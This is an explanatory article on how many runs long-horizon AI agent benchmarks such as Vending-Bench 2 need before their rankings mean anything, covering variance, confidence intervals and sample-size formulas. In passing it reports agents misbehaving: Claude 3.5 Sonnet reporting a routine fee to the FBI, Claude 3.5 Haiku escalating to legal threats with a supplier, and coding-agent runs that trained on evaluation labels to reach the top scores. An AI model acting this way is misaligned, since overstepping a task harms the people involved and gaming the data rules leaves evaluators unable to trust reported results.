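# How many runs a long-horizon agent benchmark needs before its rankings mean anything

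## What is a run of a long-horizon benchmark, and what does its score estimate?

A long-horizon agent benchmark is a test in which an AI agent manages a simulated business, game or project through hundreds or thousands of linked decisions and receives a score based on the final outcome. The agent is a large language model (a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time) connected to software that lets it take actions such as sending email, placing orders, changing prices and keeping notes. Developers usually publish the results as a leaderboard with one average score per model. Each average comes from only a handful of runs, or complete passes through the simulation, and the same agent can make a large profit in one run and go bankrupt in the next. How far a reader can trust the ranking depends on how many runs there were and how much their scores differed. People who simulate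 queues and factories studied this statistical problem for decades before there were AI agents to rank.

### One year of Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a typical case. The agent starts with $500 in the bank and manages one vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, emails them, negotiates and pays. The goods go to a storage room, and the agent uses other tools to move them into the machine. Sales depend on the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price. The machine costs $2 a day, and if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row, it is bankrupt and the run ends.

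Andon Labs also added obstacles. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens.

The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock is not counted. The original test, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), scored net worth, including cash still inside the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. An agent that fills its storage room in late December therefore scores lower under the new rule than it would have under the old one. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, while the leading model averages about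 $15,500.

One complete, independent pass from the opening $500 to the final balance is a *run*. Simulation textbooks call it a replication.

### The agent, the world and two sources of chance

A run involves a scaffold and an effort setting as well as a model. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In the original Vending-Bench, the scaffold was a plain loop. At each step the model received the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and it could save older material in a scratchpad, a key-value store or a searchable database. The *effort setting* controls how much a model reasons before it acts, for example low, high or max. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with twenty vending machines and 180 simulated days, ran every model at the highest effort it supports.

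Changing the scaffold or the effort setting changes the agent being tested, even if the name on the leaderboard stays the same. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), eight models ran an online shop for a simulated year under two scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most under ReAct, a minimal controller, while Qwen3.7-Max earned the most under Hermes, which adds code execution, planning and memory.

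Both the simulator and the model introduce randomness. The simulator draws random numbers to decide how many customers turn up or whether a delivery is late. The *world seed* is the number that fixes those draws. In *KiranaBench* (2026), where a model runs a neighbourhood shop for 30 days, the seed determines the shop's starting stock and cash, its customers and its suppliers, so all the models play through the same month.

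*Sampling randomness* comes from the model's own outputs and remains even when the world seed is fixed. At each step the model computes a probability for each possible next token and draws one token, so two runs from the same seed soon contain different emails and then different orders. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely the model draws, does not remove this variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents at temperature zero and still got different scores from run to run. They point to rounding in the arithmetic, parallel processing and the way servers group requests as causes.

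### Five runs in round numbers

Suppose an agent plays Vending-Bench 2 five times and finishes with $11,000, $7,000, $0, $5,000 and $7,000. (The figures are invented.) The *mean* is the total divided by five, or $6,000.

The *standard deviation* measures how widely runs spread around their mean. To calculate it, we subtract the mean from each balance, square the differences, add them up, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root. In thousands of dollars, the differences here are 5, 1, −6, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 64, dividing by 4 gives 16, and the square root is 4, so the standard deviation is $4,000.

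The *standard error* measures how uncertain the mean is. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here $4,000 ÷ √5, or about $1,800. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs. More runs will not shrink the standard deviation towards zero, because it measures how much the agent's score on the benchmark varies from run to run.

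A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range:

mean ± t × (standard deviation ÷ √n)

Here n is the number of runs and t is a multiplier from a standard table, larger when n is small. For five runs and 95% confidence, t is about 2.78, so the interval is $6,000 ± $5,000, or about $1,000 to $11,000. If a hundred people each made five runs and calculated an interval this way, about 95 of the intervals would contain the agent's true mean. The formula works best when results fall fairly evenly around the mean. It is less reliable when a cluster of runs ends in bankruptcy at zero and a few runs end with very large sums.

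The same five runs can therefore yield "± $4,000", "± $1,800" or "± $5,000", depending on which quantity is reported. Backlund and Petersson label their shaded bands as one standard deviation. Andon Labs prints a ± figure beside each balance on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard but doesn't label which quantity it is.

### Why a suite of short tasks is steadier

Many well-known agent benchmarks consist of separate short tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 software problems, and an agent passes or fails each one. A single run averages 500 results, so bad luck on one problem tends to offset good luck on another. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents on the full set ten times, and the standard deviation of an agent's score across runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points.

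Elementary probability predicts a spread of about that size. If the agent solves task i with probability p(i), and outcomes are independent across tasks, the variance of the share solved (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of p(i) × (1 − p(i)) over all N tasks, divided by N². This is at most 1 / (4N), so with 500 tasks the standard deviation is at most about 2.2 points, whatever the values of p(i). Even this small a spread led Bjarnason and colleagues to warn that the two- or three-point gains that papers report from single runs may be noise.

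A run of a year-long simulation produces one final balance from thousands of decisions. Those decisions don't average out noise as the 500 tasks do, because each depends on the ones before it. Shi and colleagues ran every model in AutoVend three times in one frozen world with a single seed. The standard deviation of final net assets was about 11% of the mean for the three steadiest models and 46% for Kimi K3. A fixed rule-based program that managed the same machines varied by only 1.1% across three different seeds. The comparison suggests that most of the spread comes from the models, although three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. The shared seed also doesn't hold demand completely constant, because runs with differently stocked machines get different draws of customers.

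A single task with a graded score poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested coding agents on one task with a continuous measure of quality, running each pairing 52 times.

### Simulations that end and simulations that settle

Discrete-event simulation is the field with the longest experience of this problem. Its practitioners model a queue, a factory or a warehouse as a series of events (a customer arrives, a machine breaks down, a delivery lands) and have a computer draw the timing and outcome of each event at random. *A Concise History of Simulation Output Analysis* (Alexopoulos and Kelton, 2017) dates the recognition that such output needs proper statistics to the late 1940s.

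Law (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas*, simulates a motor-vehicle office with five clerks. The average customer waited 10.37 minutes on the first simulated day and 2.17 minutes on the second, although the office and its rules were the same. He had a usable estimate only after 25 simulated days, with a mean of 5.68 minutes and a 95% interval from 4.58 to 6.79. The first pitfall he lists is the belief that one run gives "the answers".

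His remedy is independent replications, in which the analyst repeats the whole run from the same starting state with fresh random numbers and keeps one summary figure from each. Waiting times within a day are not independent, since a long queue delays everyone in it, but the averages of separate days are, so the formulas for the mean, the standard deviation and the confidence interval apply to them directly. Similarly, five runs of a vending business give five independent final balances, but the 365 daily balances within one run are far from independent, because each day's balance is mostly carried over from the day before.

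The summary figure to keep depends on what the analyst wants to know. A *terminating simulation* has a natural end, specified in advance, and the quantity of interest depends on both the starting state and the stopping point. Law gives the examples of an office that closes in the evening, a battle that lasts until one side has won, and a company that plans its orders for the next twelve months from its current stock. *Steady state* means long-run behaviour that no longer depends on the starting conditions. The normal hourly output of a factory that never closes is a steady-state quantity, and data from the first days, when the factory is still empty, would distort the estimate.

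The final balance in Vending-Bench 2 is a terminating quantity, like the twelve-month stock plan. A run ends after a year, or earlier if the fee goes unpaid for more than ten consecutive days, just as the battle can end early. The starting balance of $500 is part of what the score measures, since an agent with $5,000 could buy far more stock in its first week. The balance also has no level to settle at, because a profitable business keeps adding to it, so a second year would end with a different balance. A MerchantBench run ends in the same way as a day at Law's office, which stays open until it has served everyone inside. No new orders arrive after day 365, but the simulator continues until the open ones have settled.

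*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) and *EcoGym* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) both use terminating simulations in Law's sense, because each stops after 365 days and takes the score over that year. Their wording can obscure this, since *E-Commerce Bench* classes business simulations as "continuing" tasks with no terminal state and *EcoGym* describes an effectively unbounded horizon. A steady-state measure for a vending agent would be something like its average monthly profit once the business is well established. An agent could do well on that measure and still finish the first year behind a rival that established its business sooner.

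### What a ranking claims

Shi and colleagues write down the target of MerchantBench as a formula:

J(π) = E[R(s_T)]

Here π is the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, s_T is the state of the shop at the end, and R(s_T) is the net assets in that state. E is the expected value, the average over every course the year might take. Each run gives one value of R, but the ranking is meant to compare agents by J, the expected value of R(s_T).

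A leaderboard ranks agents by their mean scores over the runs performed, but readers take it as a ranking by expected score, and the two rankings can differ. Suppose agent A has an expected score of $6,000, agent B has an expected score of $5,000, and single runs of both have a standard deviation of $4,000. If each agent makes five runs and the five-run means are normally distributed, B will have the higher mean about one time in three. The leaderboard would then be correct that B scored higher in these runs, but a reader who concluded that B is the better agent would be wrong.

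Benchmarks differ in what they count as "every course the year might take." If each run uses a new world seed, the expected score averages over randomness in both the world and the model. If all runs share one seed, the expected score applies only to that world, and even a thousand more runs would not show whether the models would rank the same way in another. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their AutoVend findings come from one environment and call for tests under varied conditions.

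Fan and colleagues went further and made both customers and supplier pricing follow fixed rules. They object to the Vending-Bench series because a language model plays the suppliers, which adds noise. Differences in outcome in their own benchmark do come from the agent's policy, but the policy is itself random, so the paper is wrong to attribute them to the policy "rather than to chance". Four of the eighteen models they tested went bankrupt in some of their five runs and survived the others.

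Long-horizon benchmarks currently estimate these expectations from very few runs. AutoVend and KiranaBench use three per model, as does *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a year at a startup. MerchantBench uses three under each of its two scaffolds, for six per model. E-Commerce Bench and both versions of Vending-Bench use five. Hu and colleagues chose five for EcoGym's vending task after trial runs varied widely, and one for each of its other two tasks, where results varied less. The length of a run is an obvious reason to do so few. A run of the original Vending-Bench took five to ten hours, and runs of its successor are longer.

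Economists who simulate markets of interacting agents also routinely average over n simulations without giving a reason for n, according to Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021) in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*. The paper cites a review of 55 agent-based models from management and organisation journals. Most fell short of acceptable statistical quality, mainly because they used too few runs.

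## Why does the same agent finish in such different places?

Two runs of one agent start with the same balance and instructions, but small differences appear almost at once. They come from the model's sampling, the world seed, the computers that serve the model, the other language models that play suppliers and rivals, and technical faults. In a long simulation, these differences have hundreds of days to grow.

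### Where the differences start

Even at temperature zero, when a model always takes the most probable token, its output can vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this variation mostly to the way servers batch requests. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, so the batch size depends on how many other customers are using it. Batch size affects the order in which the processor adds up long lists of numbers, and because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a different total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text continues differently from there.

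Thinking Machines sent the same request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). The first difference appeared around token 103. When the model ran on code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions matched, but customers of a commercial model can't install that code on the provider's servers. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding runs also diverge early, within the first few percent of their tokens.

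Setting the temperature to zero may not even narrow the spread of scores. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran several reasoning methods repeatedly at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. Scores spread about as widely at zero as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely, although some of the methods may also make random choices of their own.

The simulated world adds its own chance events. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), an agent manages a lending company's finances for 132 simulated months, and the simulator generates new random noise for every trial.

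Other language models inside the simulation also make results vary. They play suppliers in Vending-Bench, but they can have other roles too. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six firms in a coffee supply chain trade with one another for 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, and a fixed background model runs the other five firms. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight companies share each 500-day market, so one company's result also depends on what its rivals happen to do. E-Commerce Bench uses rules to set supplier prices, but a language model still phrases the replies. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the phrasing varies between runs, and different wording can be enough to change an agent's next message.

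Technical faults can look like differences between agents. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) began *Beyond pass@1* with a trial of twelve models on tasks of different lengths. For three models on free accounts, the daily quota ran out after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. Two others returned errors throughout because their only provider had no capacity. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliable infrastructure is part of an agent's reliability. That makes sense for a company choosing a service, but in a ranking of models, the scores would partly reflect the limits of the tester's account.

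Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, repeated an attempt when the infrastructure failed but scored it when the agent failed. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, started again whenever an agent left no trained model to score. Gemini 3.1 Pro left a model to score at the first attempt on only 13 of 20 benchmarks, and needed five attempts on one of the others. These failures were the agent's own, so starting again removed some of its worst results. Zhong and colleagues say this probably inflates its average.

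### How one late delivery can end a business

In the original Vending-Bench, a supplier confirms an order by email with an expected delivery date. The agent's day starts in the morning, but the goods may not arrive until later. If the agent tries to stock the machine at once, it gets an error because the storage room is still empty. If it waits for the delivery notice, it loses a few hours.

Backlund and Petersson describe a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook an error for a system failure. Instead of waiting, it searched for a nonexistent support team and declared the business closed. When the $2 daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a financial crime. That run lasted about 18 simulated days. In another run, the same model tracked its stock and average sales, noticed that weekends were busier, and finished with the highest net worth of its five runs.

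Two feedback loops enlarge the initial difference. First, what the model writes becomes part of its input at later steps. After missing a delivery, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote to the supplier every day and cut its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. Second, an empty machine earns nothing, and an agent without income can't pay for new stock. The effects also take time to show. *Business Arena* (2026), a marketplace simulation, lists delayed feedback and linked decisions among the features that distinguish such tests from short tasks.

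*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) weakens the text loop in its vending simulation by making each decision a fresh request, containing the current state of the business and at most eight summaries of recent steps. Final profits still varied widely for some models, which suggests that the business loop alone can cause much of the variation.

Khanal and colleagues attribute a shortfall in success on long tasks to errors that carry over from one step to the next, but their figures don't establish this. If steps fail independently, the success rate on a task four times as long should be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. That predicts 33% for the model Qwen3 30B, which solved only 22% of the long tasks. But errors that cluster in the same runs leave more runs with no error, which would push success above the prediction. Harder steps in the longer tasks would explain the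 gap more simply. The Vending-Bench transcripts are better evidence that errors persist, since they show a single mistake shaping hundreds of later messages.

### Five hundred days of compounding

When an agent reinvests its profits, a small but lasting difference in growth rate becomes a large difference in the final balance. Suppose two runs start with $500, and one grows by 0.5% a day while the other grows by 0.7%.

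| Day | 0.5% a day | 0.7% a day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $581 | $616 | 1.06 |
| 100 | $823 | $1,004 | 1.22 |
| 250 | $1,740 | $2,860 | 1.64 |
| 500 | $6,053 | $16,357 | 2.70 |

After a month the runs are 6% apart. The ratio of their money after n days is (1.007 / 1.005)ⁿ, or roughly e^(0.002n), so by day 500 the second run has 2.7 times as much.

Ordinary daily luck has a much smaller effect. Suppose both runs had the same average growth, but each day's growth varied independently with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Good and bad days would partly cancel, so the accumulated variation would grow only with the square root of time. After 500 days, a run would typically be about 25% above or 20% below the median. The lasting difference of 0.2 points matters more because it adds up in the same direction every day. A better supplier, or a pricing habit the agent adopts in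 the first week and never reconsiders, can therefore matter more than a year of noisy demand.

Compounding also skews the results. A third run that grew by 0.3% a day would finish with $2,236. The three growth rates are evenly spaced, but the balances are $2,236, $6,053 and $16,357. Their mean is about $8,200, well above the middle balance.

Growth rates of this size occur in practice. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1,431,425 in a year, equivalent to growing steadily by 0.73% a day. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) averaged ¥416,252, or 0.39% a day. Over the year, a difference of about a third of a percentage point a day compounds to a 3.4-fold difference in the final amount.

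A business's growth stops compounding when it has little left to reinvest in. The machine in the original Vending-Bench has twelve slots, and once they are full of well-priced goods, extra cash can't buy many more sales. After that, differences between runs grow roughly in proportion to time. E-Commerce Bench lets an agent operate up to four stores, which leaves more room for reinvestment.

### Bankruptcy and other one-way exits

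Bankruptcy is an *absorbing* state in most business benchmarks, meaning that a run that enters it can never leave. A bad week in the tenth month costs the agent some profit, but the same week in the first month can end the run and eliminate all the profit the agent might have made later.

Backlund and Petersson tested how the starting balance and daily fee affect results, with five runs of GPT-4o mini at each setting. When they cut the starting balance from $500 to $100, the agent sold far fewer items. When they raised the daily fee from $2 to $5, every run ended before day 100. A starting balance of $2,500 helped slightly, but the runs varied too much for a firm conclusion.

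Even rare bankruptcies can dominate the standard deviation. Suppose an agent goes bankrupt with probability q and finishes at zero. Otherwise its balance has mean M and standard deviation s. Across all runs the mean is (1 − q) × M, and the variance is

(1 − q) × s² + q × (1 − q) × M²

If q = 20%, M = $10,000 and s = $1,500, the overall mean is $8,000. The first term of the variance is 1.8 million and the second is 16 million, so the standard deviation is about $4,200. Bankruptcy accounts for nine-tenths of the variance, and the scores form two clusters, one at zero and one around $10,000. About one time in three, a set of five runs will contain no bankruptcy (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the agent will then look more profitable and more consistent than it is.

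A single recurring mistake can make many runs end the same way. In the startup simulation of He and colleagues, failure to spot adversarial clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

Cheng and colleagues also stop a run after 20 days without a successful order and hold its profit at the last value, so a run can reach an absorbing state without financial ruin. Only one of Hy3 Preview's five runs reached day 365, and most of the others ended under this rule, but the model still averaged a profit of $1,555. Its score depends on both how well it traded and when it stopped ordering.

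### The first Vending-Bench runs

Backlund and Petersson published their results in February 2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the runs show how much one agent's results can vary. Each run started with $500 and ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent went bankrupt.

| Agent | Mean net worth | Lowest run | Runs that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 3 of 5 |
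| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 4 of 5 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 1 of 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 1 of 5 |

The mean for Gemini 1.5 Flash doesn't represent any of its five runs. Four failed within days without a sale and must have finished between $476 and $500. Given the mean, the fifth must have reached about $900. Sonnet had the highest mean by far, but o3-mini made money more often.

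Every model had runs that derailed, and few recovered. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out its commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation stopped. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception: it gave up early, but hundreds of messages later it rechecked the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

A full context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once, does not seem to be the only reason agents stop making sales. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day its sales stopped. Sonnet's memory was full by day 51 on average, but its sales continued until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, with a 95% interval from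 about −0.6 to 0.75. Nine averages are too few to rule out that a full memory contributes.

The human baseline was one person who played once, for five hours. One run gives no standard deviation, and the "lowest" human score is the only one. A model's lowest score comes from five runs, which gave it more chances to do badly. Backlund and Petersson note this but still expect people to vary much less than models, citing the participant's own estimate that bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played.

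### Fifty-two runs of one coding job

*Identical Runs, Different Results* measured the spread on a task with no simulated customers or suppliers. A coding agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late and has up to 40 experiments to improve the predictions. The program is then scored on one million flights that the agent never sees. The score, called AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The study combined three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, prompt, budget and type of machine.

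Among runs that obeyed the task's rules, repeated runs of the median pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. That is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the means of the best and worst of the six pairings. It is also a third to a half of the average improvement over the starting program, which was between 0.021 and 0.031.

The spread came from the programs the agents wrote, and possibly from changes at the companies hosting the models, which the study could not hold constant. Scoring error was too small to explain it. Retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002, and the choice of test flights contributed about 0.0005.

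The scores had outliers at the top but no cluster at the bottom. Agents were told to submit their best version, so a failed experiment took time but did not spoil earlier work, and every run that obeyed the rules beat the starting program. The seven highest scores all came from the ten runs, out of 312, that broke the data rules, for example by training on labels reserved for evaluation.

### A discovery that two runs made and two missed

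Zhong and colleagues asked agents to improve published machine-learning models for science, giving each run eight GPUs and twelve hours. In October 2026 they reported four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on each of six benchmarks.

Gains from routine engineering varied little between runs. On a genomics benchmark, the four improvements were 6.1%, 5.8%, 6.4% and 6.2%. On images of Mars, where the agent replaced one component with a stronger one, they ranged from 44.3% to 47.6%. Even a large gain can be very stable if every run achieves it the same way.

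The exception was PFDelta, a benchmark on the flow of electricity through power grids. The gains in its four runs were 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%. The two larger gains depended on a non-obvious change to the training objective, which the other two runs did not find. The mean is 47.9%, but no run came within 15 points of it. The gains form two clusters, as with bankruptcy, although every run succeeded.

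That one discovery could change the order of the agents. The main results use Opus's 64.4% run, which gives it an average of 10.4% across 20 benchmarks, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.6%. If they used the 29.4% run instead, Opus would average about 8.7% and fall behind. Zhong and colleagues say they don't treat the averages as a leaderboard because results vary from run to run.

### Five runs that nearly agreed

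Repeated runs don't always differ much. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low effort five times on 50 tasks that involve operating a desktop computer. It scored 87.62 once and 91.62 four times, a standard deviation of 1.79 points. In the lower-scoring run, the agent failed two tasks that it completed in the other four runs. Its score on each of the remaining 48 tasks was the same in all five runs.

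The agent's actions varied between attempts. On one spreadsheet task it used between two and seven batches of actions, and all five attempts earned full marks. In the slowest attempt it entered the formula row by row, and in the fastest it filled the whole column at once. The check looked only at the finished spreadsheet, and the next task started from a fresh desktop, so an inefficient method affected neither the score nor later tasks. The agent was also close to certain to succeed or close to certain to fail on nearly every task, so its results could vary little between runs. Harder tasks of the same kind, with success rates nearer 50%, would produce a wider spread of results.

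### Which benchmarks to expect a wide spread from

Apart from the small test of starting balances and fees, these studies didn't vary the relevant features one at a time, so comparing them can only suggest causes. Scores are most likely to spread widely when one chain of decisions produces the whole score and the agent reinvests its gains. If the agent also has little money to spare and bankruptcy is permanent, a cluster of runs fails. A large reward for a single discovery can split the results in the same way, even where bankruptcy is impossible. Using language models to play the other parties adds variation that a world seed doesn't control. Scores are steadier when they average many separate tasks, or when an agent can keep its best result so far.

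How much results vary between runs depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In AhaBench's vending simulation, GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 earned almost the same average profit, $2,884 and $2,834, and each completed all five runs. The published confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about $360 for GLM and $1,620 for Opus. One agent's standard deviation is therefore a poor guide to how many runs another agent will need, even on the same benchmark.

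## How many runs does it take to tell two agents apart?

The number of runs needed depends on how much each agent's scores vary from run to run and on the size of the difference the comparison has to detect. Simulation analysts run both systems several times independently, calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two means, and use the variation between runs to work out how many more they need. The same method works for AI agents, and the scores that Andon Labs had posted for Vending-Bench 2 by September 2026 show how many runs it can require.

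### Intervals from five runs

The table lists the top three agents with their averages over five runs. The leaderboard doesn't define its ± figures, so the last two columns give the 95% t-interval for each agent's mean, treating the figures as standard errors in one column and standard deviations in the other.

| Agent | Mean balance | 95% interval if ± is a standard error | 95% interval if ± is a standard deviation |
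|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 | $12,500 to $18,500 | $14,200 to $16,800 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 | $5,400 to $17,000 | $8,600 to $13,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 | $7,700 to $14,200 | $9,500 to $12,400 |

Two such intervals can overlap even when the data clearly separate the agents, so a comparison needs an interval for the difference itself. The usual choice is Welch's:

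(x̄₁ − x̄₂) ± t × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the two agents' means, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their runs, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The square root is the standard error of the difference. The multiplier t depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the runs contain about the spread:

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² ÷ [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

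Welch's interval doesn't assume that both agents vary equally, which matters here because the ± for Opus 5 is almost twice Astra's.

For Astra and Opus 5, ν is about 6 and t is about 2.45. The gap between the means is $4,333. If the ± is a standard deviation, the interval for the true difference is about $1,750 to $6,900, and Astra is ahead. If it is a standard error, the interval is about −$1,400 to $10,100, so five runs each can't rule out that the two agents are equal or that Astra earns $10,000 more.

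The gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is $245, with a margin of ±$2,600 on one reading and ±$5,800 on the other. Both intervals are too wide to show which model is better.

### What the ± probably means

There is some evidence for each reading. Backlund and Petersson drew bands of one standard deviation in the original Vending-Bench paper, but Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2* page, which republishes another Andon Labs leaderboard, gives that leaderboard's uncertainty as a standard error.

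The size of the figures also suggests that the ± is a standard error. Single runs of the top ten models would then vary by 11% to 42% of their means, compared with 5% to 19% if the ± is a standard deviation. The higher range is close to what Shi and colleagues found in AutoVend, although that benchmark has different rules and used only three runs per model.

The number of runs behind the leaderboard's averages is uncertain. The leaderboard lists five, but a chart in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows the same averages for Astra and Opus 5 with the caption "average of six runs per model". The calculations below assume five runs for the leaderboard.

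### The sample-size formula

Suppose each agent makes n runs, and let σ₁ and σ₂ be the true standard deviations of their single-run scores, which s₁ and s₂ estimate. The standard error of the difference between their mean scores is then √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n).

In a test at the 5% level, a difference counts as significant when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Two equal agents would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time. The observed gap varies around the true difference, Δ, so if Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the test would detect it only half the time.

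*Power* is the probability that a comparison detects a true difference of a stated size. To raise it from 50% to 80%, Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting Δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84) standard errors and solving for n gives the number of runs per agent:

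n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

The first factor is 7.84 at 80% power. Raising the power to 95% replaces 0.84 with 1.64 and increases the factor to about 13, which requires about two-thirds more runs. Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs needed.

If the ± is a standard error, multiplying it by √5 gives single-run standard deviations of about $2,400 for Astra and $4,680 for Opus 5. With Δ = $4,333,

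n = 7.84 × (2,400² + 4,680²) / 4,333² ≈ 11.6

so each agent needs 12 runs. If the ± is already the standard deviation, n is 2.3, which rounds up to 3. The formula treats the standard deviations as known, and replacing 1.96 and 0.84 with the corresponding t values raises the answers to about 13 and 4.

Detecting a true difference of $245 between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 would take about 3,800 runs of each model if the ± is a standard error, or about 750 if it is a standard deviation. With five runs each, the better model would come out ahead only 54% of the time in the first case and 59% in the second.

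### Choosing the difference first

These calculations use the observed gap as Δ, which is convenient for judging a published table but poor for planning a new test. The observed gap is uncertain, and people tend to follow up on large gaps, some of which are inflated by chance. A tester should instead set Δ beforehand to a difference that would matter in practice.

The median ± among the top ten models is about $1,260. For two agents with that typical spread, the formula gives these numbers of runs per agent:

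| Difference to detect | Runs each if ± is a standard error | Runs each if ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 8 | 2 |
| $2,000 | 32 | 7 |
| $1,000 | 125 | 25 |
| $500 | 498 | 100 |

Five runs per agent are enough to detect a difference of about $5,000 under the first reading or $2,200 under the second. Apart from Astra's lead over Opus 5, the gaps between adjacent agents in the September top ten were no more than $1,320.

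By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had moved to the top of the table with $16,484 to Astra's $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The post, from a Chinese AI news outlet, gives no ± figures. If Carbon varies as much as Astra, confirming the $970 lead would take 97 or 20 runs each, depending on the reading. The same post puts Claude Fable 5.2 twelfth with $9,628, nine dollars above GPT-5.6 Sol's September average. Confirming that difference, which is too small to matter to a buyer, would take more than 300,000 runs each even under the more favourable reading.

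### Did Grok 4.7 beat Opus 5.5?

In September Andon Labs ran three new models six times each. Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235. The company said this was the first time a Grok model had beaten the newest Claude Opus.

The announcement doesn't report the spread for either model, but their predecessors' spreads give a rough estimate. The September leaderboard lists ± $1,604 for Grok 4.6 and ± $2,094 for Opus 5, which could be standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations and the new models vary as much, the 95% interval for Grok's advantage runs from about −$1,100 to $3,700, and two equally good agents with these spreads would finish at least $1,302 apart in 23% of six-run comparisons. If they are standard errors, the interval runs from about −$4,100 to $6,700, and the share rises to 59%.

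The new models could vary less from run to run than their predecessors. For six runs each to establish a difference of $1,302, both models would need a standard deviation below about $1,010. If the ± is a standard deviation, only GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Terra in the September top ten meet that condition. If it is a standard error, only Terra does. With the predecessors' spreads, detecting a true difference of this size would take 33 runs each under the first reading and 161 under the second.

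Andon Labs also had the two models and GPT-6 Sol compete in four games of Vending-Bench Arena, where the agents run vending machines at the same location. GPT-6 Sol finished well ahead, as it did in the solo runs, but the other two models switched order, with Opus 5.5 averaging $8,094 and Grok 4.7 averaging $7,930. The company says the arena matches the solo results, but that is true only of GPT-6 Sol's lead. Grok scored higher in its six solo runs, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is the better agent at this task.

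The same post reports that Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5. If both models vary as much as Opus 5 did, confirming that $1,947 gap would take either 19 or 91 runs of each model.

### What the answers cost

Andon Labs estimates that one simulated year costs $104 for GPT-6 Sol, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $810 for Astra. The estimates use providers' list prices without the discount for cached input, so an actual bill could be lower. In the table, we assume that Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 cost as much per run as Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol has no published ±, so its rows use GPT-5.6 Sol's ±$1,338.

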